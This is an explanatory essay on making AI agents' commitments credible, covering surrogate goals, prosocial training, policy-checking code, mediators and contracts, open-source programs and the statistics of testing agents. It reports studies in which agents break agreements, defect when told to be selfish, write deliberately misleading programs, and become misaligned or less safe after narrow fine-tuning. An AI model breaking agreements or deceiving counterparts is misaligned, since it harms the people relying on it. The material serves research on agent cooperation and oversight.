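A developer could train an agent to care about how others fare instead of training it to keep agreements. In *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough*, Huang, Tharas and colleagues (2026) study agents that maximise their own payoff plus λ times everyone's total payoff, including their own. They call an agent prosocial if its λ is above zero. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 point and raises the total by 1, so an agent cooperates if λ is greater than 1.

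They argue that such agents are needed because contracts have gaps. In their example, two firms deploy agents to write software together. A contract can require each agent to contribute, but neither firm can observe how hard the other's agent works, so self-interested agents contribute with low effort. Huang and colleagues prove that when a contract has to treat different situations alike, self-interested agents sometimes fall short of the best joint outcome under any available contract. The proof is short because it assumes most of the result, namely that in some of those situations no contract makes the best outcome stable.

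Their second result compares the agents' own payoffs in dilemmas where an individual always gains by defecting, cooperation always raises the total payoff, and every agent prefers everyone cooperating to everyone defecting. Without a contract, self-interested agents will all defect, and each will get a lower payoff than it would if all the agents were prosocial enough to cooperate.

A prosocial agent avoids breaches that lower the total, but it may still commit those that only move money from one side to the other. In the Trust Game described earlier, a second player who defects after being trusted takes 10 points from the first player and gains 10. The total is 20 either way, so no value of λ gives the second player a reason to cooperate. The same is true of the ContractSim customer who withholds the final $6. The results of Huang and colleagues don't apply to such cases, because they require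 cooperation to raise the total. By contrast, the caterer who leaves after the first delivery gains $46 and costs the customer $230. This lowers the total by $184, so a λ above 0.25 would prevent the breach.

One study tested five models on games with hidden effort, using system prompts rather than training to make the agents selfish or prosocial. The table shows the percentage of the time that play in the Prisoner's Dilemma reached the best joint outcome, averaged over the models.

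| | Told to maximise own payoff | Given neither instruction | Told to maximise the group's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| No contract | 0.0 | 9.2 | 99.5 |
| Contract that nobody enforces | 10.4 | 88.7 | 100.0 |
| Contract enforced by code | 38.9 | 87.3 | 99.9 |

In the middle column, where the models had no instruction about whose payoff to favour, they rarely cooperated without a contract but nearly always did after agreeing to one, although they had been told that nobody would enforce it. Ordinary training seems to have already given the models a disposition to keep agreements. Their cooperation could also be partly a response to the negotiation, in which the prompts suggested fines and other ways to support cooperation.

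Whatever its source, the tendency disappeared when the models were told to be selfish. With that instruction and an unenforced contract, four of the five models never reached the best outcome, and GPT-5.4 Mini accounts for the whole 10.4%. A counterpart who can't see the prompt has little reason to rely on a disposition that the operator can switch off with one sentence.

Huang and colleagues report that a single defecting agent can make a group of prosocial agents collapse, and that the defector does particularly well when it has no other exploiters to compete with. They suggest that agents might inspect each other's code before cooperating, which relates to Gauthier's condition that keepers must be able to recognise each other.

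### Burning money instead of buying advertisements

Some useful dispositions concern threats rather than agreements. Suppose Bob lets an AI agent make some of his business decisions, and a rival, Alice, threatens to spend $100 on ads attacking his business unless the agent withdraws from the local market. Bob loses the market if the agent gives in, but if it refuses, Alice may waste $100 just to hurt him.

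A surrogate goal is an added goal that redirects such threats towards something harmless. Bob makes his agent care as much about Alice burning $100 of her own money as about her spending $100 on the advertisements. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead. This costs her the same and is just as likely to work, but if the agent refuses and she carries out the threat, Bob loses nothing.

Suppose the advertisements would cost Bob $500 in sales, the agent gives in to 40% of threats, and Alice carries out every threat that fails. With the original threat, Bob loses an average of 60% × $500 = $300 to advertising, plus the business he gives up when the agent gives in. With the surrogate threat, he loses only that business. In both cases, Alice gets her way 40% of the time and spends $100 the other 60%.

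The two response rates have to match. If the agent gave in to only 10% of the threats to burn money, Alice would go back to advertising. If it gave in to 70%, Bob would lose his market more often than before, and Alice would have more reason to threaten him.

Surrogate goals therefore pose a commitment problem of the kind MacIntosh describes. Once Alice has threatened to burn her own money, Bob would prefer his agent to let her burn it. But she will make that threat only if she trusts that the agent is disposed to take it seriously.

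*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché et al., 2026) points out two advantages of surrogate goals over other commitments. A surrogate goal doesn't make Alice, the potential threatener, worse off, as a commitment by Bob to ignore all threats would. Bob also doesn't need to work out how strong Alice's position is, as he would if he wanted to pay her in advance not to threaten him.

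Alice may stick with advertising because she has no reason to prefer one threat to the other. Bob could address this by making his agent slightly less willing to give in to the original threat, but this could hurt him if Alice failed to notice the surrogate goal. Oesterheld and colleagues tested the version in which the agent treats both threats alike, partly because they expected it to be harder to achieve.

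### Four ways to give an agent a surrogate goal

They compared four methods:

1. A simple prompt explains surrogate goals and tells the model to adopt one.
2. Fine-tuning trains the model to respond to a surrogate threat as it would have responded to the original one.
3. A three-step scaffold calls the model separately for detection, translation and response.
4. A variant of the scaffold uses a model fine-tuned for the translation step.

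In the scaffold's first call, the model checks whether the situation contains a surrogate threat. If it finds one, a second call has it rewrite the situation with the corresponding ordinary threat, so that "I'll burn $100" becomes "I'll spend $100 on advertisements against you". In the third call, the model makes a decision based on the rewritten text, or on the original text if it found no surrogate threat.

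Each call starts with a fresh context, so the model that makes the decision never sees the surrogate threat or any explanation of surrogate goals. If the first two steps work perfectly, the agent has to respond to both threats the same way, because it is answering the same question. A model that did all three steps in one context would still have the surrogate threat in front of it, and might refuse because that threat couldn't hurt its principal. The explanation of surrogate goals might also make it reason more like a game theorist.

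The scaffold therefore avoids the commitment problem by withholding a fact from the part of the agent that makes decisions. This works only while the operator leaves the scaffold in place.

Fine-tuning changes the decision itself. The researchers collected the model's written reasoning and decisions about ordinary threats, then trained it to produce the same text in response to the corresponding surrogate threats. The method worked surprisingly well, even though the surrogate threats involve burning money and the target text never mentions it. One drawback is that the agent's explanation may discuss harm that nobody threatened, which would make the explanation a poor guide to its decision.

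They also tried training the model on responses from GPT-4, a stronger model. In one version GPT-4 responded to ordinary threats, and in another it reasoned explicitly about surrogate goals. Training on the model's own responses worked better than training on GPT-4's responses to ordinary threats.

All the fine-tuning used GPT-3.5, in April 2024. That model is several generations old, so the results don't show how well the method would work on a current model.

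### Measuring the match

Oesterheld and colleagues wrote 101 scenarios with GPT-4's help, then filtered and corrected them by hand. In each scenario, the model can only give in to a threat or refuse. In one, a fraudulent company wants a restaurant owner called David to buy a listing in its online directory. In the ordinary version, the company threatens to spread damaging rumours about his restaurant. In the surrogate version, it threatens to burn the money that spreading the rumours would have cost. Every scenario also has a pointless version, with a threat such as spending the money on pineapple pizzas.

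At first, some models never gave in to any threat, so they would have passed the test without having a surrogate goal. Even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones. The researchers therefore adjusted the basic prompt until the models' decisions varied and the models mostly ignored pointless threats. The results apply to agents with that prompt and provide little evidence about how models respond to threats by default.

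For each scenario, the researchers sampled 20 decisions from each model to estimate how likely the unmodified model was to give in to the ordinary threat and how likely the modified model was to give in to the surrogate threat. The error is the average squared difference between these two probabilities across the scenarios. If the unmodified model gave in 50% of the time and the modified model 40% of the time, the squared difference would be 0.01. An average of 0.001 corresponds to a gap of about 3 percentage points.

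With only 20 decisions per threat, chance alone can produce a large apparent error. If both probabilities are 50%, each estimate has a variance of 0.25/20 = 0.0125, so the squared difference between the two estimates averages 0.025, equivalent to a gap of about 16 percentage points. The researchers used a formula that removes this effect on average. The corrected error can be negative when the true gap is very small.

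### Results and side effects

Fine-tuning matched the responses best. The three-step scaffold did almost as well, and the simple prompt did far worse. The table summarises this result and two of the side effects.

| Method | Match between surrogate and ordinary threats | Response to ordinary threats | Change when money may burn without a threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt | Much worse | Changed noticeably | Just over 5 points with written reasoning, over 10 without |
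| Fine-tuning | Best | Almost unchanged | About 9 points |
| Three-step scaffold | Close second | Almost unchanged | 1 to 5 points |

Fine-tuning's narrow lead over the scaffold is weak evidence that it works better. Only GPT-3.5 was fine-tuned, and that model refused so many translation requests that the scaffold produced answers for just 55 of the 101 scenarios. The good results for the two methods therefore come mostly from different models. The simple prompt's poor results are stronger evidence, since they held across the models tested.

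The last column comes from 1,216 further scenarios in which the agent could stop money from burning but nobody had made a threat. An agent with a surrogate goal should behave normally in these cases and not, for example, spend its principal's money campaigning against an art installation that burns banknotes. Some scenarios used the word "threat" in another sense, as when a bush fire threatens a house full of cash.

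The scaffold did best here because it passes a situation on unchanged unless it detects a surrogate threat. Fine-tuned models changed their behaviour by about 9 percentage points, but they also had the simple prompt in these tests, so the training may not explain the whole change. Their training examples contained only threats, so they were not trained to keep their behaviour the same in other situations.

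Neither fine-tuning nor the scaffold made models noticeably more likely to give in to pointless threats, while the simple prompt had inconsistent effects. Oesterheld and colleagues also ran standard tests of general knowledge, mathematics, programming and truthfulness, and checked whether models still agreed with the same statements about their values. Fine-tuning and the scaffold had little or no effect on these results. The simple prompt greatly lowered Claude 3 Opus's scores on some capability tests, apparently because the model refused more questions. It didn't have this effect on GPT-4, but it made GPT-4 refuse many more of the questions about values.

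On balance, Oesterheld and colleagues favour the scaffold, and their evidence supports this for an operator who wants the behaviour with few side effects. They tested whether the agent behaves as intended, but no threatener took part in the experiment, so they did not test whether one would believe that it does. They propose measuring how much other agents can extract with surrogate threats compared with ordinary ones, which would come closer to testing the commitment.

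The scenarios also leave out some difficulties of real bargaining. Bob's agent might respond to hostile advertising by running its own advertisements, but it isn't obvious what the equivalent response to burning money would be. A threat to advertise might also draw in a third company, when a threat to burn money would not. In such cases, the operator would have to decide what "the same response" means before training the agent to give it.

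### Whether trained dispositions carry over

A counterpart needs the disposition to hold in its own case, which may not resemble the training examples. In their main fine-tuning experiments, Oesterheld and colleagues trained the model on 69 scenarios and tested whether it applied the surrogate goal in 32 others. But all the scenarios came from the same process and involved burning money. A good score shows that the model learned more than a list of answers, but not how it would respond to a new kind of surrogate threat. In a harder version, every training scenario involved an immoral threat and none of the test scenarios did, but Oesterheld and colleagues don't single out that version when they discuss the results.

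A search found no experiment that trained a language model specifically to keep its promises, although one may exist. The nearest work trains models to cooperate. In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) fine-tuned a small model on a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. One of their training rewards penalised the agent for defecting against a partner that had just cooperated, which is close to a rule against being the first to break an agreement. They found that some of the learned strategies carried over to other simple two-action games.

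That is encouraging, but the other games were similar to the first, and the honesty of ordinary models varied widely across announcement games. A developer who trained an agent to keep its word in one kind of deal would have to test it separately in others.

The effects of training can also spread further than intended. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained models to write insecure code without telling the user. Some of the models then gave hostile or deceptive answers to questions unrelated to code. Nobody knows whether training an agent to keep promises would spread similarly, perhaps by making it more honest in general or by making it refuse valid releases from its promises.

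### Whether they last

Fine-tuning can remove a disposition as well as create one. Tennant and colleagues showed that their training could make an agent unlearn a selfish strategy, and the method does not appear to be limited to selfish strategies.

Further training may weaken a disposition even if nobody intends it to. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) found that ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards an agent for its results, made initially cooperative models opportunistic in games where agents gain by cheating. This is worrying for commitment, because an operator with access to the weights might well train a negotiating agent by rewarding its profits. They also found that a different training method produced agents that cooperated and were hard to exploit, so the loss of cooperation isn't inevitable.

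Harmless-looking training can have a similar effect on other dispositions. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) found that training on benign data made models somewhat more willing to answer harmful requests (*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*). Their evidence is about refusals, and a habit of keeping agreements could be more or less durable than a habit of refusing.

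A disposition may also be missing from a developer's next model. Huang and colleagues estimated λ from how models played simple games without a contract or any instruction about whose payoff to favour. Their estimates were 4.1 or more for GPT-4o, 0.11 for GPT-5.4 and zero for GPT-5.4 Mini. The GPT-4o figure is uncertain because that model's choices were much more random. Still, a counterpart who had learned to trust an agent running on GPT-4o would have had little reason to keep trusting it after an upgrade.

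## Fixed code, mediators and locked tools

Training and prompting change what a model is likely to write. The scaffold determines what happens to that text, so it can remove an option entirely. An agent instructed never to issue refunds still has a small chance of issuing one in every conversation. If the operator removes the refund tool, and the agent has no other way to move money, that chance is zero. The agent may still write "I've refunded you", but the customer won't receive any money.

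The scaffold for surrogate goals used code to control the model's input. Code that controls which actions an agent can take is simpler, and it works even if the model would otherwise act differently.

### A payment limit

Suppose a company gives its purchasing agent a payment tool that rejects any payment above $5,000. To pay a supplier, the agent writes a request with a recipient and an amount, and the scaffold compares the amount with the limit. It forwards a request for $4,800 to the bank but returns an error for a request for $5,200. The supplier can't get a payment above the limit approved by persuading the agent, because the code that checks the amount doesn't use the conversation as input.

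The limit works like the bet Schelling's house buyer made. A supplier that knows about it and wants $5,200 has to lower its price or lose the sale. But if the goods cost the supplier $5,100 and are worth $6,000 to the company, the limit backfires by ruling out a deal that would have left the two sides $900 better off in total.

The limit also leaves the agent many ways to misspend money. It can make two payments of $2,600 unless the operator also caps the total. It may have another way to spend, such as a browser with a saved company card, or the authority to sign orders that the accounts department then pays. It can pay the wrong supplier, or pay for goods that never arrived.

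It can also not pay, which is what a supplier worries about most. Removing an option can enforce a promise not to do something, but to enforce a promise to act, the operator has to hand the act to a program, such as one that pays $4,800 as soon as the warehouse scans the delivery. Escrow services and blockchain contracts already do this with money that neither side can take back. Such an arrangement would have stopped the ContractSim customers from withholding the last payment. It wouldn't have kept the caterer from leaving after the first delivery, because a program that can hold back money still can't prepare the food.

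### Checking actions against a policy

Two studies from 2026 measured how well code can enforce rules on τ²-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers of an airline or a shop. The agents receive a written policy, but many of the airline's tools don't enforce it. For instance, the cancellation tool checks that a booking exists and then cancels it, even if the policy forbids cancelling that fare. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) found in *Reason Less, Verify More* that 78% of the failures of an agent running on GPT-4o-mini left a wrong record in the airline's database without producing an error message.

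The researchers put four checks between the agent and the database. Each check examines the proposed action and the current records, then allows the action or rejects it with a reason. Unlike the ledger of promises, which the agents wrote themselves, the checks don't depend on the model's statements. GPT-4o-mini's success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and by almost the same amount when the researchers repeated the test with new random seeds. The share of tasks it completed in all five attempts rose from 8% to 26%.

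The checks helped most when a customer lied. In one task, the customer lies to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. Agents succeeded in all 16 attempts with the checks and in at most one of 16 without them. The cancellation check uses the database, so the customer's story doesn't affect the result.

Nearly all of the improvement came from the cancellation check, whose 161 rejections were all correct. Only 2 of the baggage check's 42 rejections were correct. Code applies a rule consistently even when the rule is bad, so an operator has to test each rule separately.

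A rejection also doesn't complete the task. In one task, the agent repeatedly triggered the same check and failed all five attempts. Part of the improvement may come from the reasons included with rejections, which the agent can use to correct its actions. Reddy and colleagues didn't test whether stating the same rules more forcefully in the prompt would have worked as well.

GPT-4o-mini is an old model, and better ones break fewer rules. With GPT-5.2, success rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but the researchers ran this test only once, and the true gain could be close to zero. The model did worse than before on three tasks in which the checks intervened. The checks still rejected actions in 43 of 250 attempts, so this stronger model also attempted forbidden actions.

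If a check crashes, the scaffold lets the action through. Reddy and colleagues chose this so that faulty code wouldn't block legitimate work, but anyone relying on a promise would want the action blocked.

### Turning a written policy into code

Writing checks by hand takes time, and a company's policy may run to dozens of rules. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) had a language model turn the policy into checks, which then ran without any model. The model's first attempts were often unusable. For example, it turned "authenticate the user before any action" into a rule that blocked every tool until the agent had identified the customer. The rule also blocked the two tools for identifying customers, so the agent could never have used any tool.

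A separate program therefore tested every proposed rule, for example checking whether the tools the rule mentions exist and accept the information it needs. It repaired or rejected 37% of the rules for the airline and 13% of those for the shop. The table shows how an agent running on a 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model performed with the finished checks. A "change" is an action that alters the database.

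| | Airline, no checks | Airline, checks | Shop, no checks | Shop, checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes carried out | 353 | 116 | 611 | 582 |
| Changes that broke the policy (%) | 66.3 | 2.6 | 30.8 | 6.9 |
| Tasks completed (%) | 39.2 | 47.6 | 52.4 | 50.2 |
| Tasks completed without a violation (%) | 32.4 | 47.6 | 41.0 | 47.8 |

The researchers counted violations with a separate set of hand-written rules, so the checks were not evaluated by their own rules. The count depends on the researchers' assumption that the policy requires the customer to approve each change separately. If one "yes" can cover several announced changes, the violation rates without checks fall to 36.8% for the airline and 13.6% for the shop. The shop's gain in clean completions then almost disappears, while the airline's remains.

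The airline results also partly reflect the choice of tasks. When Yu and colleagues used Llama 3.3 70B instead, the checks raised the share of completed tasks from 22.8% to 46.8%, although the agent made only 28 changes in 250 attempts. It must therefore have changed nothing in at least 89 of its 117 successes. Evidently, an agent can complete many of these tasks by leaving a booking alone, which inflates the score of any system that blocks actions.

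A single sentence in the prompt also greatly reduced breaches in ContractSim. The two tests are too different to compare their rates, but their remaining failures differ in kind. In the shop, 21 of the 40 remaining violations fell under two rules that the model had never turned into code. An operator can find and permanently close a gap like that, whereas a model that usually follows an instruction can still break it at any point. The code also let through one forbidden change, even though the same rules rejected it when the researchers replayed the conversation.

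Rigid rules can make an agent fail at work that requires judgement. In a banking test, the agent could pay only accounts that the customer had named or paid before, so it refused to pay a legitimate bill whose account number appeared only on the bill. Success on ordinary banking tasks fell from 79.2% to 70.8%, though this may be chance. In the worst of the other settings, checks lowered success by 76 percentage points. Most of the losses came from tasks in which the agent had to act on something it had read, such as an address in a document. A company that promised to pay only known suppliers would have the same problem with every new supplier.

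Code can enforce only what it can check. It can compare a price with a limit or a date with a deadline, but somebody has to judge whether an agent has kept a promise to "deliver good work".

### Handing the decision to a mediator

A limit on one agent's tools doesn't solve the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player wants to commit only if the other does too. A mediator can solve it. This is a third party that follows a published rule and decides for any player who chooses to delegate to it. For example, it could cooperate for both players if both delegate, and defect for a player who delegates alone.

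If the other player delegates, delegating earns 2 points, while defecting earns only 1 because the mediator then defects for the other player. If the other player chooses its own move, delegating and defecting both earn 1 point against a defector and 3 against a cooperator. So a player who cares only about points never does worse by delegating than by defecting, and does better if the other player also delegates.

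A contract changes the payoffs instead. In the Trust Game, the second player could agree that if it defects, it will give the first player 11 points, which is more than it would gain by defecting.

In CoopEval, Tewolde and colleagues compared these two devices with two that leave players free to defect, repetition and reputation. Under repetition, the same players have an 80% chance of playing another round together after each one. Under reputation, players get new partners every round and see those partners' past behavior. One version shows only a partner's own recent games, and another adds the history of that partner's partners.

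The researchers tested six models, counting Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning as two, and told each to maximise its own points. The models played the Prisoner's Dilemma, the Trust Game, a three-player public goods game, and the Traveler's Dilemma, in which players name prices and gain by slightly undercutting each other. For mediators and contracts, every player proposed a design and the players voted on which to use. They could still decline to delegate or to accept the contract.

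In the table, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column comes from a simulation in which models that earn more become more common.

| Mechanism | All models equally common | After successful models spread |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| Reputation, with partners' partners | 0.227 | not measured |
| Reputation, own record only | 0.321 | not measured |
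| Repetition | 0.587 | 0.992 |
| Mediator | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| Contract | 0.801 | 0.999 |

The order of the top three is uncertain because the margins of error for mediators overlap with those for both contracts and repetition, but all three clearly did better than no mechanism.

### Why mediators and contracts did best

Game theory doesn't explain the ranking. Tewolde and colleagues prove that selfish players can sustain cooperation under all four mechanisms, although universal defection also remains stable. In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, Tewolde suggests that some mechanisms are easier for a model to understand. A contract states the new payoffs, and a mediator leaves each player with one choice, whether to delegate. With reputation, an agent has to infer a partner's next move from that partner's history. This fits the finding that agents did worse when they saw more history.

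Enforcement probably matters too. With a mediator or a contract, an agent has to make one good decision, and software then carries it out. Under repetition and reputation, the agent is tempted to defect again in every round, and a bad start can spoil later rounds. In two of the four games, models other than Gemini undercut or contributed nothing 50% to 100% of the time in the first round under reputation.

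A group also needs only one good proposal, because a model that designs poor contracts can still vote for a better one and accept it.

Some models used the devices badly. GPT-4o scored only 0.243 with mediators. It sometimes recognised that delegating was the best choice but chose at random to stay unpredictable. A binding contract protects an agent from breach, but not from agreeing to poor terms. With contracts, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Tewolde and colleagues describe as sometimes "overly nice", scored 0.557. Gemini without reasoning scored 1.138, more than it would have got from full cooperation, which is possible only if other players get less than full cooperation would have given them.

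The game's software enforced the agents' commitments by moving the points and making the mediator's moves, so a player that had accepted a contract couldn't withhold the points it owed. CoopEval therefore measures how well agents use a binding device that somebody else has built and everyone can trust. Without this enforcement, a contract is the kind of agreement that agents often broke in ContractSim.

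Repetition is the exception, since it reached 0.992 after selection even though players were free to defect. But it works only if both sides expect to keep interacting, and no player knew which round would be the last. The customers in ContractSim did know, and the last payment was the one GPT withheld.

Reputation may work even less well outside the experiment. CoopEval gave each player an accurate record of its partner's past games. Wyse and colleagues point out that a real agent may have no stable reputation to protect.

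A counterpart can also use a trustworthy mediator to test an agent's intentions. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026) describes a simulated marketplace with a mediator that charges no fee, so an agent that delegates gives up only the chance to defect. An honest agent loses nothing by delegating, so a refusal suggests that the agent may intend to defect. But an agent may also refuse out of confusion, as GPT-4o's random choices suggest.

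Breaching a contract in that marketplace carries a fixed penalty of 6 points, twice the value of one traded unit. That penalty alone would deter an agent from withholding one unit but not three.

### Agents that learn to commit

The benefits of enforcement don't depend on language. Zhu, Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, studied agents that contain no language model and learn by trial and error to earn more points. They call their setting a Markov Commitment Game. Each round has three stages:

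1. Every agent announces what it proposes to do.
2. Every agent sees all the proposals and decides whether to commit to them.
3. If all agents commit, the game carries out the proposals. If any agent declines, they all choose freely.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, trained agents almost always proposed cooperation and committed to it, but they almost never cooperated when the joint commitment failed. They would also commit to a deal in which they defected while the other agent cooperated, so training hadn't made them more altruistic. They refused deals in which they cooperated while the other agent defected, so a partner that always proposed to defect couldn't exploit them.

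In the same study, agents trained with a method based on contracts with payments never found a contract that both would accept, and they ended up defecting. Contracts did best in CoopEval, perhaps because language models can write terms and read each other's proposals, while the trained agents had to discover a good contract by chance.

Another game from Zhu and colleagues shows why the length of a commitment matters. If exactly one of the two players gives way, that player loses 1 point and the other gains 2. Otherwise both get nothing. Committing for a single round doesn't help, because no selfish player will agree to give way. When the agents could commit for several rounds, they learned to take turns, which earned each of them 1 point every two rounds.

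As in CoopEval, the environment enforced every commitment. The agents learned when to accept a binding plan but could not back out of one.

### Programs that read each other

An agent can also commit by writing a program and letting the program act in its place. In an open-source game, each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before choosing a move. Suppose both players in the Prisoner's Dilemma submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to itself and defects otherwise. Both get 2 points, and if one of them switched to a different program, that player would get at most 1. This is called a program equilibrium, because neither player can gain by changing its program.

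The identical-program rule is fragile because a single extra space makes two programs differ. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, describe a more flexible program called FairBot, which cooperates only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. A theorem in logic shows that two FairBots will both find this proof and cooperate, even though each one's decision depends on the other's.

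However, no method can work out what every possible program will do, so Lin and colleagues propose using language models to read programs and estimate their behavior. They tested the idea on games in which players mainly need to coordinate, so their results are limited evidence about cases where a player gains by breaking a commitment. A player that wants others to trust it can also submit a short, simple program that is easier for them to understand.

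Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested how well models read such programs. They took 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma from a public library and asked models to predict whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds against a partner that always cooperates. They removed comments and descriptive class names so that models couldn't infer the answer from a name like "Tit for Tat".

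The best model, o4-mini, was right 88.0% of the time. It still reached 84.2% when the researchers replaced every name in the code with meaningless text. Weaker models improved greatly when they reasoned step by step. Mistral Small, for example, went from 40.2% to 79.7% on the original code. Programs that make random choices were harder to predict.

In the Trust Game, an 88% chance of cooperation would be more than enough to justify trusting the partner. But the test covers only one very simple partner, and the models probably know many of these strategies from their training data. The library also includes no programs written to mislead a reader. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well read code better.

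Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had pairs of Kimi K2 agents write their own programs. Each match had ten "meta-rounds". In each meta-round, both agents wrote a program, and the two programs played ten rounds of a game against each other. Before writing the next program, each agent could read its opponent's last one and see how the game had gone. Some agents were told only to maximise their payoff, some were also told to avoid deception and exploitation, and others were told to deceive when it helped.

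The deceptive agents wrote programs designed to mislead, but they didn't do much better than their opponents. All three types scored best against the cooperative agents, so the cooperative agents were exploited, but only moderately. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the programs became simpler over time and settled on variants of tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move.

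The programs examined each other's code most in the first meta-round and much less after that. The agents increasingly relied on their opponents' past moves, as players do under ordinary repetition. That seems sensible, because an agent could rewrite its program before every meta-round, so each program committed it for only ten moves. An agent could learn from its opponent's code what the opponent had been bound to do, but the opponent could now submit a different program.

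## What the other side can check

A supplier that doesn't know about the purchasing agent's $5,000 payment limit may hold out for $5,200 and lose a sale it could have made at $4,900. Telling the supplier about the limit may not help unless the supplier can check it, since a buyer without a limit could make the same claim.

### A slightly unreliable view

Checks are rarely perfect, and in theory even a tiny error can matter a lot. In *Commitment and observability in games*, Bagwell (1995) asked whether a player still gains from moving first when the other player sees the move imperfectly. Turocy (2016) gives the payoffs of Bagwell's example in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*. The first number in each cell is the leader's payoff, and the labels here are informal.

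| | Follower yields | Follower stands firm |
|---|---|---|
| Leader is aggressive | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| Leader is restrained | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

The leader gets 1 point less by being aggressive than by being restrained, whatever the follower does. The follower does better to yield to an aggressive leader (2 points instead of 1) and to stand firm against a restrained one (4 instead of 3). If they choose at the same time, the leader is restrained, the follower stands firm, and each gets 4 points. If the follower sees the leader's move before choosing, the leader can commit to aggression. The follower then yields, and the leader gets 5 points, 1 more than without the commitment.

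Now suppose the follower sees the wrong move 1% of the time. In a pure-strategy equilibrium, each player follows a definite plan and neither could gain by changing its own plan. There are two plans to consider for the leader:

1. The leader plans to be aggressive. The follower expects this, so it treats any sign of restraint as an error and yields anyway. But then the leader could switch to restraint and get 6 instead of 5, so this is not an equilibrium.
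2. The leader plans to be restrained. The follower treats any sign of aggression as an error and stands firm. Switching to aggression would lower the leader's payoff from 4 to 3, so this is an equilibrium.

A follower who is certain of the leader's plan has no reason to look at the evidence, so the only pure-strategy equilibrium is the outcome without commitment. This holds even if the follower makes only one error in a million.

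Van Damme and Hurkens replied in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* (1997) that this conclusion depends on ignoring mixed strategies, in which players choose partly at random. With a 1% error rate, there is an equilibrium in which the leader is aggressive 99% of the time. The follower always yields when it sees aggression, and yields 49% of the time when it sees restraint.

The follower is willing to do this because, when it sees a sign of restraint, the leader is now as likely to be aggressive and misread (99% × 1%) as restrained and read correctly (1% × 99%). At even odds, the follower expects the same number of points from yielding as from standing firm. It yields to an aggressive leader about 99.5% of the time and to a restrained one about 49.5% of the time, so the leader averages 4.99 points either way and keeps nearly the whole gain from commitment.

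Turocy calculated that an equilibrium of this kind exists as long as the follower sees the leader's move correctly at least 75% of the time. *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games* (Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger, 1996) extended the reply to games with more players, except those whose payoffs line up in special ways.

The equilibrium without commitment remains, so the theory doesn't settle which equilibrium people will reach. In *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, Huck and Müller (1998) had students play a similar game for five rounds. With a 1% error rate, the number of leaders who chose the committing move rose from 13 out of 20 in the first round to 19 in the last. With a 10% error rate, it rose from 7 to 14. This supports van Damme and Hurkens, but in *An Evolutionary Analysis of Bagwell's Example*, Oechssler and Schlag (1997) found that most of the learning processes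 they modelled can still end without commitment.

### A published prompt that may not be in use

The same analysis applies to the Trust Game. Suppose an operator secretly chooses between a system prompt that makes its agent cooperate and one that makes it defect. The counterpart checks which prompt is running, with a 1% chance of error, and then decides whether to trust the agent. In the only pure-strategy equilibrium, the operator runs the defecting prompt, the counterpart doesn't trust the agent, and each gets 4 points. But in a mixed equilibrium, the operator runs the cooperative prompt 99% of the time and earns 9.95 points on average, compared with 10 under a perfect check. As in Bagwell's example, this equilibrium requires a check that is right at least 75% of the time.

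Publishing the prompt does not meet that requirement. In Bagwell's game, the follower's evidence contains random errors but still depends on what the leader did. An operator can publish the cooperative prompt whichever prompt it actually runs, so the published text is cheap talk. It becomes useful if something else connects it to the running prompt, such as an auditor with access to the servers or a serious risk that an employee will expose a false publication.

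Checking also has a cost, and *The Fragility of Commitment* shows that in many standard games of competition between firms, even a small one removes the value of commitment. A follower who is sure of what it will see won't check, so the leader is free to break its commitment. In the Trust Game, random checks can be enough to sustain cooperation, provided the operator can't predict them. If a perfect check costs 0.1 points, there is an equilibrium in which the counterpart checks 62.5% of the time and otherwise trusts without checking, while the operator runs the cooperative prompt 97.5% of the time.

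### How many trials are enough

A counterpart can test how the agent behaves instead of checking its prompt. Testing directly measures whether the agent follows through, whatever causes it to. The number of trials the counterpart needs depends on how much it could lose.

Suppose the counterpart gains $1 when the agent keeps a promise and loses $100 when the agent breaks one. With a breach rate of b, trusting the agent yields (1 − b) − 100b dollars on average, which is positive only if b is below 1/101, or about 1%. An agent with a 1% breach rate has a 0.99ⁿ chance of completing n independent trials without a breach, which falls below 5% at 299 trials. So a counterpart that sees no breach in about 300 trials can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. If it sees one breach, it needs roughly 475 trials in total to reach the same conclusion.

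In the Trust Game, where the first player needs only an even chance of cooperation, five clean trials would do.

A test of this size is practical in a simulation such as ContractSim, but none of the models tested there came close to passing. Even with an added instruction not to breach first, the lowest breach rate was 2.8%.

The test would also reject many agents that are good enough. An agent with a true breach rate of 0.5% is worth trusting in this example, but it has a 78% chance of breaching at least once in 300 trials. Operators would need agents considerably better than the deal requires, or counterparts willing to run longer tests.

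The calculation assumes that the trials resemble the real case, which is harder to achieve than running enough of them. In ContractSim, a test that ended one week early would have made GPT-5.6 Sol look like an excellent customer. Similarly, 300 runs of a catering contract would have been little help in predicting how Claude Opus 5 handles a contract for computing services, however narrow the statistical margin. The counterpart also has to test the whole agent, with its prompt, tools and memory, because the same model can behave very differently in another scaffold.

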